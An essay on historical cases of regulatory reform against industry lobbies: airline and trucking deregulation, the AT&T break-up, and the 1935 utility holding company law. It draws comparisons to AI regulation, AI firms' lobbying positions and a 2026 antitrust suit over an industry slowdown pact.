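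Cannon's committee had jurisdiction over airlines, so the subcommittee presented its work as a study of the Board's procedures. Cannon approved the money, probably without reading the memo that explained what it was for. The first hearing, in autumn 1974, was about Freddie Laker, a British airline owner. The authorities would not let him sell cheap transatlantic flights. Breyer had learned that the transportation secretary went straight from a White House meeting on inflation to a meeting where he urged airlines to raise their prices.

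The main hearings began in February 1975. The first day made the front page of the *New York Times* because Barnum testified for a Republican administration in support of a Democratic senator. Kennedy did not know that Barnum and Breyer had written the questions and the answers the night before. Breyer spent five of the six days on how the Board set fares and routes and only one on mistreated passengers, although stories about dogs arriving frozen would easily have made headlines. Southwest Airlines, which flew only within Texas, sent its president to explain how he could charge so little. Breyer recalled on PBS hearing that people who used to drive across Texas with chicken coops on their cars now took the coops on the plane.

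Breyer then wrote a 300-page report that set out both the case for reform and the objections to it. He had hoped only to make the Board listen to the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. But when Kennedy asked about the freeze on new routes, the Board's acting chairman replied that it was over. Breyer dates deregulation from that answer, though he is describing his own success and concedes that this is only his view. By his account, the report came to matter beyond the Senate because a friend on Carter's presidential campaign wanted a concrete example of less government helping consumers, and the report was ready to use.

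The Board also had critics on its own staff. One of its lawyers, Michael Roach, was told only which airline had won a route and had to write the reasons for the award. He made them up, and the Board published them unchanged. In 1975 the Board asked another official, Roy Pulsifer, to study its own work. He chose Keyes, the economist who had started the argument in 1949, for his team. In July the team recommended that Congress abolish controls on entry, exit and fares over three to five years.

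The Ford administration sent Congress a bill, but Levine did not expect it to pass. In 1976 he predicted that the Board would become slightly stricter about fare increases and slightly more generous with routes, since the airlines, the manufacturers and the chairmen of the relevant committees all preferred things as they were. His forecast was wrong, though it was sensible on Olson's and Stigler's reasoning.

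### United breaks ranks and the Board loosens its rules

United, the largest airline, complained that it had won almost no new routes in eight years. It endorsed deregulation in 1975, according to the Hoover essay, but FEE, a free-market group, dates its change of position to September 1976 and adds that Continental and Airwest had joined it by June 1977. Pan American, which had few domestic routes and wanted more, also came to support deregulation. Most of the others did not. *Who stands where?*, an airline newsletter published in spring 1977, reported that most regional airlines opposed the legislation, and that their association wanted Congress to limit deregulation at first to the busiest markets. American, Eastern, Delta and TWA were firmly against the legislation, as was Allegheny, a regional airline that later did very well.

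A split like this makes it harder for an industry to convince Congress that reform would ruin it. The trunk airlines' association had already damaged its credibility. In 1974 its president testified that looser rules for charter flights would be "the beginning of the end" of the national air system. The Board loosened the rules anyway, and two years later Cannon observed that United had gained more from them than anyone else. The unions also did less than they could have. The pilots' association had much to lose, but it had no full-time lobbyist.

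John Robson, whom Ford appointed to chair the Board in 1975, began approving discount fares and more charter flights in 1976. Breyer thought him too timid, but Robson's successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, credited him with "some very important initial steps". Kahn (1986), in *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, says that when he arrived in 1977 he knew which direction he wanted to take but had no detailed plan. He meant to go slowly, but he found that partial deregulation created more distortions and justified complaints than it resolved. After about nine months, some airlines had concluded that it was the worst arrangement of all, which gave them a reason to want Congress to complete deregulation.

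Kahn's changes also lowered fares, because airlines could now compete on price, and raised profits, because new airlines had not had time to enter. Breyer says politicians thought they had "found nirvana". The timing was partly luck, since the losses came later. Opponents argued that the Board could manage reform without a new law, but the statute and past court decisions limited how far any chairman could go, and another chairman could have reversed the changes.

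Cannon was suspicious at first but ended up sponsoring the bill. His committee approved it 11 to 2 after eighteen drafting sessions (Ascik 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). The Senate voted 72 to 21 against an amendment to make free entry a temporary experiment, and passed the bill 83 to 9 (Voteview, 95th Congress). The House approved the final text 356 to 6. The guest list for the signing, published by the Eno Center for Transportation (2023), included people from United, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, a manufacturers' association and an organisation of freight shippers. The Airline Deregulation Act phased out control of routes and fares, and the Board closed on 31 December 1984.

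Nobody can be sure which of these steps was essential. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, calls the California and Texas fares "probably indispensable" to persuading sceptics like Cannon. Borenstein and Rose find no single explanation entirely satisfactory, particularly for why deregulation happened in 1978. Scholars still dispute whether ideas or shrinking profits mattered more.

### Trucking

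Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935. A trucking company needed the Commission's permission for each route and type of cargo, and existing carriers could object. Carriers also set rates together under an exemption from antitrust law. Trucking companies kept more of the gain from regulation than airlines did. Nancy Rose's estimates from the 1980s put the rents of regulated companies that combined small shipments from many customers at about 15 per cent of revenue. Drivers received a share of these rents through higher wages.

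Economists had criticised these controls too, and a 1973 *Yale Law Journal* article by Nader and Mark Green collected estimates of their cost. Kennedy took up the subject once the airline reform seemed to be working, and the lawyer David Boies ran the inquiry. Breyer says that by then the airline case had made deregulation "a consumer issue" and the coalition was already in place.

Carter's appointees at the Commission began approving most applications for new routes, and in 1979 they proposed to go further. The truckers and the Teamsters asked Congress to stop them. Cannon asked the Commission to wait and promised a bill by the following June. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 wrote most of the Commission's changes into law instead of reversing them. Objectors now had to prove that a new carrier would harm the public, truckers could change their rates within a set range without permission, and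 carriers lost much of their right to set rates jointly. Ellig (2020) describes the Act as removing rate and route regulation, but the Commission kept some of its powers until the 1990s.

In hindsight, the industry was wrong to assume that Congress would be friendlier than the Commission. The Commission was already eroding the industry's old position by granting more permits, so blocking a bill would no longer have saved it. Accounts differ on how hard the industry fought. Derthick and Quirk thought the truckers and Teamsters did everything they could, but Breyer, who was not involved, heard that the Teamsters did not fight hard and suspected "some monkey business" between them and Cannon. In 1982 a federal jury convicted the Teamsters' president, Roy Williams, of conspiring to bribe Cannon to help block deregulation. Prosecutors did not charge Cannon.

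### What happened to fares, firms and workers

Fares fell, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to deregulation. At a Brookings (2024) event Breyer said that fares had halved in real terms. But average revenue per passenger mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after 1978, about as fast as the 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before, when jets were replacing older aircraft. A fairer comparison is with the fares the Board's formula would have allowed, which the Department of Transportation still calculates. In 2011 actual fares were 26 per cent below that level, a gain to passengers of about 31 billion dollars that year.

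Borenstein and Rose then question their own figure. The formula assumes planes 55 per cent full, and by 2011 they were 83 per cent full, so each flight's costs were spread over 51 per cent more passengers. If 80 per cent of costs do not depend on the number of passengers, the formula's fare should be multiplied by

$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{1.51} \approx 0.73,$$

which lowers it by 27 per cent and wipes out the gain. This adjustment seems too generous to the Board, because it assumes that regulated airlines would have filled their planes, and the old system had encouraged them to do the opposite. Borenstein and Rose still see little reason to regret deregulation. But the benefits were uneven. Fares fell most on long routes, stayed higher at airports where one airline dominated, and in 2011 left nearly a third of economy passengers paying more than the formula fare.

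New airlines arrived quickly, and most of them failed. By 1984, new entrants numbering 47 had joined the 23 or so airlines that the Board had protected, but 48 airlines left the industry through merger or collapse between 1984 and 1987. Only seven of the carriers that began interstate service by 1984 were still flying in 1990. *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines* (Borenstein, 2011) put the industry's domestic losses since deregulation at nearly 60 billion dollars, most of them after 2000.

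Mergers between 2008 and 2013 then combined Delta with Northwest, United with Continental, Southwest with AirTran and American with US Airways. These four airlines now carry about two-thirds of domestic traffic, or three-quarters or more including the regional airlines that fly under their brands. Ten trunk airlines had about 90 per cent in 1978, so the national market does not have the many competing firms that reformers hoped for. But passengers in 1958 rarely had more than two airlines to choose from on a given route, and low-cost carriers have since lowered fares wherever they fly.

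Some supporters of deregulation became disillusioned. In The American Prospect (1992), a former deregulator wrote that the reformers had been right only in thinking that airline managers understand customers better than officials do. Breyer later wrote, in a passage that the John Locke Foundation quotes, that nobody had foreseen how far the change might unfairly harm airline workers. Predictions that flying would become unsafe proved even less accurate. Kahn reported in 1986 that accident rates on scheduled US airlines had fallen by more than a third.

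Trucking changed in a similar way, but with less concentration. The economist Thomas Gale Moore found that full-truckload rates fell by about a quarter in real terms between 1977 and 1982, and that the number of licensed carriers more than doubled during the 1980s, to over 40,000. Many large unionised companies closed, and the Teamsters lost much of their membership among drivers.

### Whether the airlines and truckers were dislodged

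Both industries had openly fought to keep the policy they lost, though United's change of mind makes this slightly less true of the airlines. Both cases also pass the ten-year test. No Congress has restored the controls on fares and routes, and Airlines for America, formerly the Air Transport Association, now praises the 1978 Act it once opposed.

The airlines lost their cartel but remained a strong lobby. Federal law still keeps foreign airlines off domestic routes and limits foreign ownership of American ones. The subsidy for flights to small towns, which Congress meant to phase out in the 1980s, still exists. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the airlines 5 billion dollars in cash and offered up to 10 billion in loan guarantees, and during the pandemic it paid about 54 billion dollars towards their wages. These were emergencies, and other industries got help too, but an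 industry without influence would probably have received less.

The truckers come closer to passing. They lost again in 1994, when Congress stopped states from regulating trucking rates and routes, and in 1995, when it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission. Trucking companies still lobby effectively on drivers' hours and safety rules, but the alliance of protected carriers and a powerful union has not recovered.

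### What AI reformers have and what they lack

Reformers of AI policy already have proposals. American legislators could copy the EU's duties for advanced models as readily as Carter's campaign borrowed Breyer's report. The AI firms also disagree with one another, as the airlines came to do. But United split from the other airlines because it wanted to compete more freely, while Anthropic is asking for rules that would bind it too.

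A legislator could also gain by acting. Kennedy needed only a neglected subcommittee, a few staff and the power to send companies questions that they felt obliged to answer. Democrats have promised investigations of AI companies, which would give a chairman the same opportunity, and a chairman who wants to be president would share Kennedy's motive. The most useful thing to copy may be Breyer's choice to spend five days on how the system worked, since hearings about one shocking chatbot conversation would probably produce a narrow fix.

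Sympathetic officials are scarcer for AI, at least in the United States, where the White House has preferred voluntary agreements with the companies. Even a willing official would have less authority than Kahn, who could deregulate airlines by using his existing powers less. Once he had begun, the airlines' complaints about the half-finished system pushed the process forward. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier models, so an official who wants stricter rules has to obtain it first. A company that dislikes half-finished safety rules can instead ask Congress to repeal them.

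The airline case differs most from AI in the evidence available. A passenger could compare the fares on two tickets for the same flight and see a difference caused only by regulation. AI offers no comparison as clear. Comparing Europe with the United States may not help, because a company that sells the same model in both places gives Americans whatever safety the European rules produce, so Americans and Europeans may look equally safe even if the rules work. The harms that matter most are rare or have not happened, so a few years without serious harm prove little either way. The difference people can see most easily may favour the companies, since a product reaching Europe months late is an obvious drawback.

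The charter flights may be a better model for AI than the California fares. The airlines made a specific forecast of disaster, the Board tried the change on a small scale, and the disaster did not happen. AI companies also forecast what testing or reporting duties would cost and how far they would set them back against China. The European duties are already in force, so a committee could ask each company what it predicted, what compliance has cost and which releases it delayed because of them. The answers would show whether the companies' warnings were right, but not how much danger the rules had prevented.

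## Rival firms and antitrust courts: the telephone monopoly

In 1976 AT&T, then the largest company in the world, asked Congress to outlaw most of its competition. The bill had 191 sponsors in Congress but never passed. Six years later AT&T agreed to break itself up to settle an antitrust suit. Officials and economists helped bring this about, as they had with the airlines, but much of the pressure came from companies that wanted AT&T's customers.

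### The Bell System's political weight

AT&T and its subsidiaries formed the Bell System. Western Electric made the equipment, Bell Laboratories did the research, Long Lines carried long-distance calls, and 22 local operating companies connected homes and businesses. Williams (1977), in *Consumer Communications Reform (H.R.8, S.30)*, put the workforce at 939,054 and the shareholders at 3 million. Bell served 82 per cent of the telephones in 48 states. The rest were served by 1,618 independent companies, which backed Bell against newcomers. Nearly every member of Congress must have had telephone workers and shareholders among their voters.

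AT&T also had an argument that politicians took seriously. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the company charged more than cost for long-distance calls, city service and business lines, and used the surplus to keep rates low for local calls, rural areas and households. AT&T said competitors would target the overpriced services, and household bills would then have to rise.

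The company had already escaped one attempt to break it up. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the system. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Harold Greene, 1983) describes how the company dealt with that suit. In 1953 AT&T's general counsel met the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference. According to the counsel's memorandum, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The defense secretary then sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, warning that separating Western Electric would damage vital defense projects.

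The parties settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, agreed to license its patents and promised to stay out of any business except regulated communications. This episode is much better evidence of capture than Olney's letter about the railroads, because it shows a company acting and the government then doing roughly what the company wanted. Still, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, also thought it unnecessary to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and the Defense Department may have believed what AT&T drafted for it.

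### How equipment makers and MCI got in

Until 1968 AT&T barred customers from connecting equipment it had not supplied. That year the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked mobile radios to the telephone network. AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective coupler from it for each piece of outside equipment.

In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI sell private lines between St Louis and Chicago. A business with offices in both cities could pay a flat monthly fee and avoid AT&T's long-distance rates. MCI then tried to sell ordinary long-distance calls as well. The FCC refused, but a federal appeals court overturned its decision in 1977. The judges accepted that there might be good reasons for a monopoly, but not "simply that AT&T got there first" (quoted in Kearney and Merrill 1998, *The Great Transformation of Regulated Industries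 Law*).

The newcomers still had sales of less than 200 million dollars in a 35-billion-dollar industry. AT&T fought them at every stage. Reason's *Playing Monopoly…For Real* reported that MCI spent 25 million dollars on lawyers over six years before it could begin service.

AT&T's prices made the fight worthwhile for its rivals. Suppose a minute of long-distance calling costs 20 cents to carry, and AT&T charges 50 cents and uses the other 30 to hold down local bills. An entrant with the same costs can charge 35 cents and earn 15 cents a minute. The caller who switches saves 15 cents, and local customers lose 30 cents of support. A few companies and their heaviest callers share the whole gain, while millions of households share the loss. By Olson's logic, the newcomers were now the small group with a strong reason to organise.

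Critics doubted that the subsidy was as large as AT&T claimed. The company warned that competition could raise basic household rates by 60 to 75 per cent. Reason magazine pointed out that this figure assumed AT&T would lose nearly all its long-distance and equipment revenue, when rivals had taken less than 5 per cent of those markets. It also noted that the FCC had found no basis for AT&T's claims of harm.

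### The Bell Bill

AT&T's chairman, John deButts, told state regulators in 1973 that he rejected competition outright. When his staff had a plan for new legislation ready in November 1975, he said it "may be the most important public affairs effort we have ever undertaken", according to *Antitrust, Computer Inquiry II and the Break-up of AT&T* from History of Computer Communications.

The Consumer Communications Reform Act of 1976, known as the Bell Bill, would have declared duplicate telephone facilities contrary to the public interest. The FCC could have licensed a specialised carrier only if its service was unlike anything a telephone or telegraph company already offered. AT&T could have bought the competitors that the bill put out of business. The bill would also have moved control over outside equipment from the FCC to the states, so a small manufacturer would have faced 50 commissions.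 Sixteen senators and 175 representatives sponsored it, and AT&T spent more than $2.5 million lobbying for it in 1976.

MCI and four other carriers formed the Ad Hoc Committee for Competitive Telecommunications in May 1976, with an annual budget of $270,000. Two trade associations, one representing equipment manufacturers and the other small and medium-sized computer firms, also opposed AT&T's position. Williams's list of organised opponents does not include households, although both sides claimed to be protecting household bills.

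The Bell Bill left no room for compromise, and the way AT&T introduced it alienated Lionel Van Deerlin, who chaired the House communications subcommittee. He announced hearings on competition in telecommunications generally, and the bill stalled. Its supporters reintroduced it in 1977, but Van Deerlin's subcommittee reportedly gave it low priority, and the Senate scheduled no hearings.

The number of sponsors had been a poor guide to the bill's chances, since sponsoring a bill pleases a large employer and commits a member to very little. AT&T also needed a new law, because the FCC had already let AT&T's rivals into the market. The obstacles to legislation that usually protect an incumbent, such as committee chairmen and the need for both chambers to agree, now protected MCI, whose allies only had to keep Congress from acting.

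### The antitrust case

MCI sued AT&T for damages in March 1974 and pressed the Justice Department to bring a case too, because only the government could ask for a break-up. Many of the department's lawyers had wanted to sue AT&T again since the 1960s. The attorney general, William Saxbe, hoped to restore public confidence in the department after Watergate, and he filed the suit in November 1974. It accused AT&T of monopolisation under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and asked the court to separate Western Electric and the local companies from AT&T.

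AT&T planned to contest the legality of the suit, delay it and seek help from Congress. Its main legal argument was that the antitrust laws did not apply because the FCC already regulated it. The first judge, Joseph Waddy, asked the FCC for its view and waited more than a year for its reply that the Communications Act did not explicitly let the agency change AT&T's structure. Waddy ruled in November 1976 that regulation gave AT&T no immunity, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Greene, who took over the case in 1978, rejected the argument again. In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) explained that a court can find such an immunity only if Congress clearly meant to repeal the antitrust laws.

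AT&T benefited even from arguments it lost, because these disputes held up discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents, for more than 30 months. Greene then sped up the case by making both sides file increasingly detailed statements of what they meant to prove and then list the facts they agreed on, which divided the case into 82 episodes. He also allowed companies with their own suits against AT&T to use material from the government's case. AT&T faced 38 pending antitrust suits in 1974 and 60 in 1981. MCI eventually won $1.8 billion, though the courts later cut the award substantially.

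The trial began in January 1981, and the government called nearly a hundred witnesses. Some of its strongest evidence concerned the couplers. It tended to show that AT&T had considered certifying outside equipment as safe instead of requiring couplers, and later concluded that this was feasible, but held back because it feared losing revenue. AT&T never found evidence that the couplers prevented actual harm to the network. In September, Greene refused to dismiss the case, finding that the evidence so far showed AT&T had broken the law in several ways over a long period.

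AT&T again had allies in the executive branch. The Defense Department warned that a break-up would endanger military communications, and a task force from several cabinet departments recommended that President Reagan drop the case. William Baxter, a law professor who now ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, had to decide. He thought AT&T could use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut rivals in competitive markets, so he continued the case.

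In October 1981 the Senate passed a bill that would have let AT&T enter new markets through a separate subsidiary without breaking up. But Tim Wirth, who by then chaired the House subcommittee, opposed it and introduced a stricter bill. AT&T's executives expected to lose in court and could no longer count on Congress, so they settled in January 1982.

Under the settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies and kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and Long Lines. It also escaped the 1956 restrictions and could sell computers. Most of the press called the deal a victory for AT&T. The two sides then tried to avoid a full court review by filing the settlement in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree. Judge Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous" and applied the Tunney Act, under which a judge must check that an antitrust settlement serves the public interest. After more than 600 public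 comments, he required several changes, including a seven-year ban on AT&T's electronic publishing over its own lines. On 1 January 1984, the local companies became seven regional companies.

### Why a court could do what Congress would not

Congress can put off a decision indefinitely, and it tends to when powerful companies want opposite things. The sponsor of several failed communications bills said on the Senate floor in 1996 that "one industry blocked the other" each time, so the courts had set policy instead (Congressional Record). A judge has to rule on a case eventually. Greene applied a law that Congress had passed in 1890, so nobody had to assemble a new majority there. He also had lifetime tenure, and the support of 191 sponsors for the Bell Bill was not evidence in the case. Weber (1995), who had worked on the 1981 bill as a Senate intern, wrote in *Congress, Industry* that Greene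 "isn't in anyone's pocket" and concluded that the courts and the executive had probably represented the public better than Congress.

But a court can act only if the plaintiff keeps pursuing the case. In 1956 another federal judge approved a weak settlement after a brief hearing, because that was what the government brought him. If Baxter had agreed with the rest of the administration in 1981, the government's case would probably have ended there, so the break-up looks more like luck than a dependable check. The private suits were more dependable, since no president could drop them.

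Kearney and Merrill compared six regulated industries and found no consistent pattern in which branch of government led reform. Courts sometimes opened markets and sometimes slowed reform. Kearney and Merrill put more weight on interest groups that discovered they would gain from change, and on a consensus among economists that regulation was failing. The telephone case fits this account fairly well. Years before Greene's trial, rivals took their disputes to the FCC and the courts and kept the Bell Bill from passing.

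### After the break-up

Long-distance prices fell substantially in the following decade, but competition's share of the drop is disputed because the FCC was also moving costs from long-distance calls to fixed monthly charges on local bills. Households paid more for local service and, according to the Federal Judicial Center, reported less satisfaction with it.

The regional companies prospered and became a powerful lobby themselves. The settlement kept them out of long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services, and they wanted to enter all three. Taylor's *Fight For The Future* describes newspapers, cable companies, MCI and AT&T lobbying together to hold them back. MCI and AT&T had been enemies, but both now feared the local monopolies. From 1993 several of the regional companies also argued in court that the law keeping them out of cable television violated their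 right to free speech, and several appeals courts agreed.

They also lobbied heavily for the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let them sell long-distance service outside their own regions immediately, but inside them only if they met certain conditions. One of the companies then sued to strike down those conditions, even though they were milder than the ban they replaced. It won in a Texas court in 1997 but lost on appeal.

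Mergers reassembled much of the old system. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought two other regional companies, Pacific Telesis and Ameritech. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself for $16 billion and took its name, and a year later it added BellSouth. Bell Atlantic merged with the New York and New England company and then with GTE to form Verizon, which later bought MCI. AT&T and Verizon therefore own six of the seven regional companies.

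AT&T passes the first test for a dislodged lobby because it fought openly for the Bell Bill and against the antitrust suit and lost both fights, though it got good terms in the settlement. It also passes the second, since the local companies stayed separate from AT&T for 21 years and nobody has restored the monopoly over equipment or long-distance calls. Its influence on other matters shrank too, and by the early 1990s it was one member of a coalition trying to hold off its former subsidiaries. But the industry fails the third test, because the local monopolies survived the break-up and their owners inherited much of the political strength that came with a presence in every community.

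### Whether AI firms are as divided as MCI and Bell

MCI and AT&T disagreed over whether MCI could operate. The recorded positions of AI firms on state safety laws differ less sharply. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI wrote to the governor in August 2025, asking California to accept federal or European commitments in place of separate state requirements. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by large technology companies, opposed the bill.

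New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar ground, became law that December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of it while asking for a federal standard. They differed more over whether federal policy should override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from those laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* against a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. Allies of the two companies also fund rival super PACs. But both companies want national rules and disagree mainly over how strong those rules should be and what states may do in the meantime.

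Chipmakers have interests further from Anthropic's, and so do open-weight developers, who publish their models for others to run. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Open-weight developers could not comply with a duty to withdraw models, so their position is closest to MCI's. Both groups would fight a licensing system that protected a few large labs, but they would probably also fight most safety rules, including good ones.

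In principle, business customers and AI labs are in conflict over regulation, because each has reason to want the other to carry the legal duties. Customers also have far more money than MCI had. So far, though, large customers have tended to seek lighter regulation for everyone, as the European companies did when they asked for a pause in the AI Act.

Rival firms are therefore better at checking protective capture than corrosive capture. Firms that sell testing or security services might profit from strict safety rules for frontier models, and insurers might prefer clients who take fewer risks, but neither group has been nearly as persistent as MCI.

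A suit like the one against AT&T would also be hard to bring against an AI lab. Section 2 requires a plaintiff to prove that the defendant has monopoly power, and the leading labs have several close competitors. Antitrust law applies more directly to the labs when they cooperate with each other.

### When the labs agree with one another

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement on something so critical. Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI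 did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. They argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs offer no internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They also cite an OpenAI official's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google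 DeepMind for several weeks as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). To win, they must prove an actual agreement, and public statements of support for an idea may not amount to one.

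A good motive may not protect the companies if they made an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited that case as a reason regulators arguably cannot weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

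Antitrust law does much less to limit joint lobbying. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961, in a case about the railroads' publicity campaign against truckers, that competitors may generally campaign together for laws that hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs in the AI suit also accept that the labs may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. So the four labs could lawfully ask for a licensing system that shut out smaller developers, but they take a legal risk if they agree to delay a model.

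Whether Congress or the agencies should reduce that risk is in dispute. Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation. The labs have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*), so a US waiver might not be enough.

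Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to give guidance, such as Justice Department letters that tell companies in advance whether the department would challenge a plan. This seems about right for sharing information on threats or test results, which need not limit what anyone sells. But an agreement on how fast to develop models would let the companies decide how much competition the public gets. One expert preferred regulation for this reason, arguing that the major developers lack the incentives to keep AI safe by themselves.

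Another expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and AT&T's couplers are a good example. AT&T said the network needed protection, designed the couplers itself and charged its rivals' customers for them. The FCC later replaced AT&T's control over this protection with a registration programme that let any manufacturer connect equipment that met published standards.

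## Investigation, structural limits and funded opponents: electric utilities

In 1935, half a century before AT&T gave up its local companies, Congress ordered the break-up of the holding companies that controlled most American electricity. This followed a seven-year federal investigation, a run of bankruptcies and a scandal over forged telegrams. The local utilities that the holding companies had owned survived as regulated monopolies. Since the 1970s, reformers have tried to check those utilities mainly by giving other people the money and the motive to oppose them.

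### How the holding companies escaped the states

An electric utility in the 1920s usually served one town or district. A state commission set its prices by adding up its costs and allowing a return on its investment. A holding company owned enough of the utility's shares to control it. By 1930, 19 holding companies controlled 90 per cent of the operating utilities (Kent 1993, *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*).

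Holding companies sold engineering, construction and management services to their own utilities, which could not look for a cheaper supplier. The utilities counted the fees as costs, so their customers paid for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, reported in a 1995 staff study that some holding companies had made profits of 50 to more than 300 per cent of the cost of providing the services.

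A state commission that objected had little power over a company in another state. The Supreme Court had ruled that states could not directly regulate interstate commerce, and in 1927 it applied this rule to wholesale electricity sales across state lines. Federal law did not fill the gap, since it covered little except licences for hydroelectric dams. The commissions also had few staff, and a holding company could outspend them in court.

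Holding companies also bought one another, which let a few people control large assets with very little money. Kent gives the example of three utilities worth 30 million dollars together. Half their capital comes from bonds, a quarter from preferred shares without votes and a quarter from voting shares, so a holding company can buy every vote for 7.5 million dollars. If that company raised its own money in the same proportions, a second company can buy all its votes for a quarter of that sum, and a third can do the same to the second. At the fourth level, a company can control all three utilities with about 117,000 dollars.

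When the utilities gain 5 per cent in value, the whole 1.5 million goes to the owner at the top, a profit of nearly 13 times the original stake. But a fall of 0.4 per cent wipes that owner out. This gave owners at the top a strong reason to push for higher electricity rates and made the whole structure fragile. Real systems usually had five or six levels.

### The federal inquiry and the Insull collapse

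In 1927 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that it had no conclusive evidence of a "power trust". Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana demanded a new study by an independent committee. The industry opposed this, and in 1928 the Senate compromised by sending the question back to the FTC, which seemed to be a win for the companies. But the Senate wanted the public to take part this time, the FTC's personnel had changed, and the new inquiry ran for seven years under three presidents.

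The investigators examined 18 top holding companies, 42 intermediate ones and 91 utilities, and published 73 monthly reports. They found that the companies had overstated assets of $8.5 billion by at least $1.5 billion. They also documented that the industry's trade association had paid professors and pressed schools to drop unfriendly textbooks.

The industry's collapse probably persuaded more voters than the reports did. Samuel Insull's Middle West Utilities supplied 5,300 communities, and its shares rose from $82.50 in 1925 to $570 in 1929. After the crash it still owed fixed interest and preferred dividends. It went into receivership in April 1932, and the $2.9 million surplus on its books became a $177.7 million deficit. Juries later acquitted Insull of fraud. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* counts 53 utility holding companies, with $1.7 billion of securities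 outstanding, that went into receivership or bankruptcy.

The bankruptcies created demand for a law, and Congress drew its content from the investigators' reports. The Act listed the abuses the investigators had found and cited their studies. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1946 and remarked that few federal statutes had been based on such exhaustive research.

### The death sentence and the forged telegrams

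Senator Burton Wheeler and Representative Sam Rayburn introduced bills on utility holding companies in February 1935. The Senate voted 56 to 32 for a version with a clause, known as the "death sentence", that would have dissolved most holding companies by 1942. *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018) reports that Congress had received more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against it by the end of June. The House dropped the clause and voted to regulate holding companies without breaking them up. The industry stressed that no investor or consumer had testified for the bill. Olson's logic of collective action predicts that silence even if most consumers stood to gain.

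President Roosevelt sent an aide to find a senator who would investigate the utilities' lobbying campaign. Wheeler declined, and Hugo Black of Alabama took the job. One day after the Senate created the investigating committee, its staff handed the chairman of the utility executives' committee a subpoena in his hotel room and took him straight to the hearing while others boxed up his papers. Black got nothing damaging from him.

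Four days later, Representative Denis Driscoll reported a suspicious number of telegrams from the small town of Warren, Pennsylvania, many from people whose surnames began with B. Another witness identified a utility lobbyist who had copied the names from the city directory. Time reported that the lobbyist, who worked for Associated Gas & Electric, had admitted sending hundreds of telegrams without permission. Time's *Black Booty* also reported that an executive from Buffalo confessed at hearings in 1936 to signing the names of some 30 relatives and friends in his home town.

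According to the U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation*, private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams. That figure doesn't establish how many were forged, because a genuine shareholder might willingly sign a message that a company sent free of charge. The 15,000 were also less than 2 per cent of the messages Beito counts. Wendell Willkie, a utility executive who later ran for president, had a point when he protested at the time that the fakes were a tiny fraction of the total.

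The forgeries still changed the debate, because members of Congress could now doubt any message they received. In August the two chambers agreed on a compromise closer to the Senate's version. It allowed a holding company to keep one connected utility system, and others only under certain conditions, with no more than two layers of holding companies above the utilities. Nobody can say how much the telegrams contributed to this outcome, because Roosevelt was also pressing hard for the bill.

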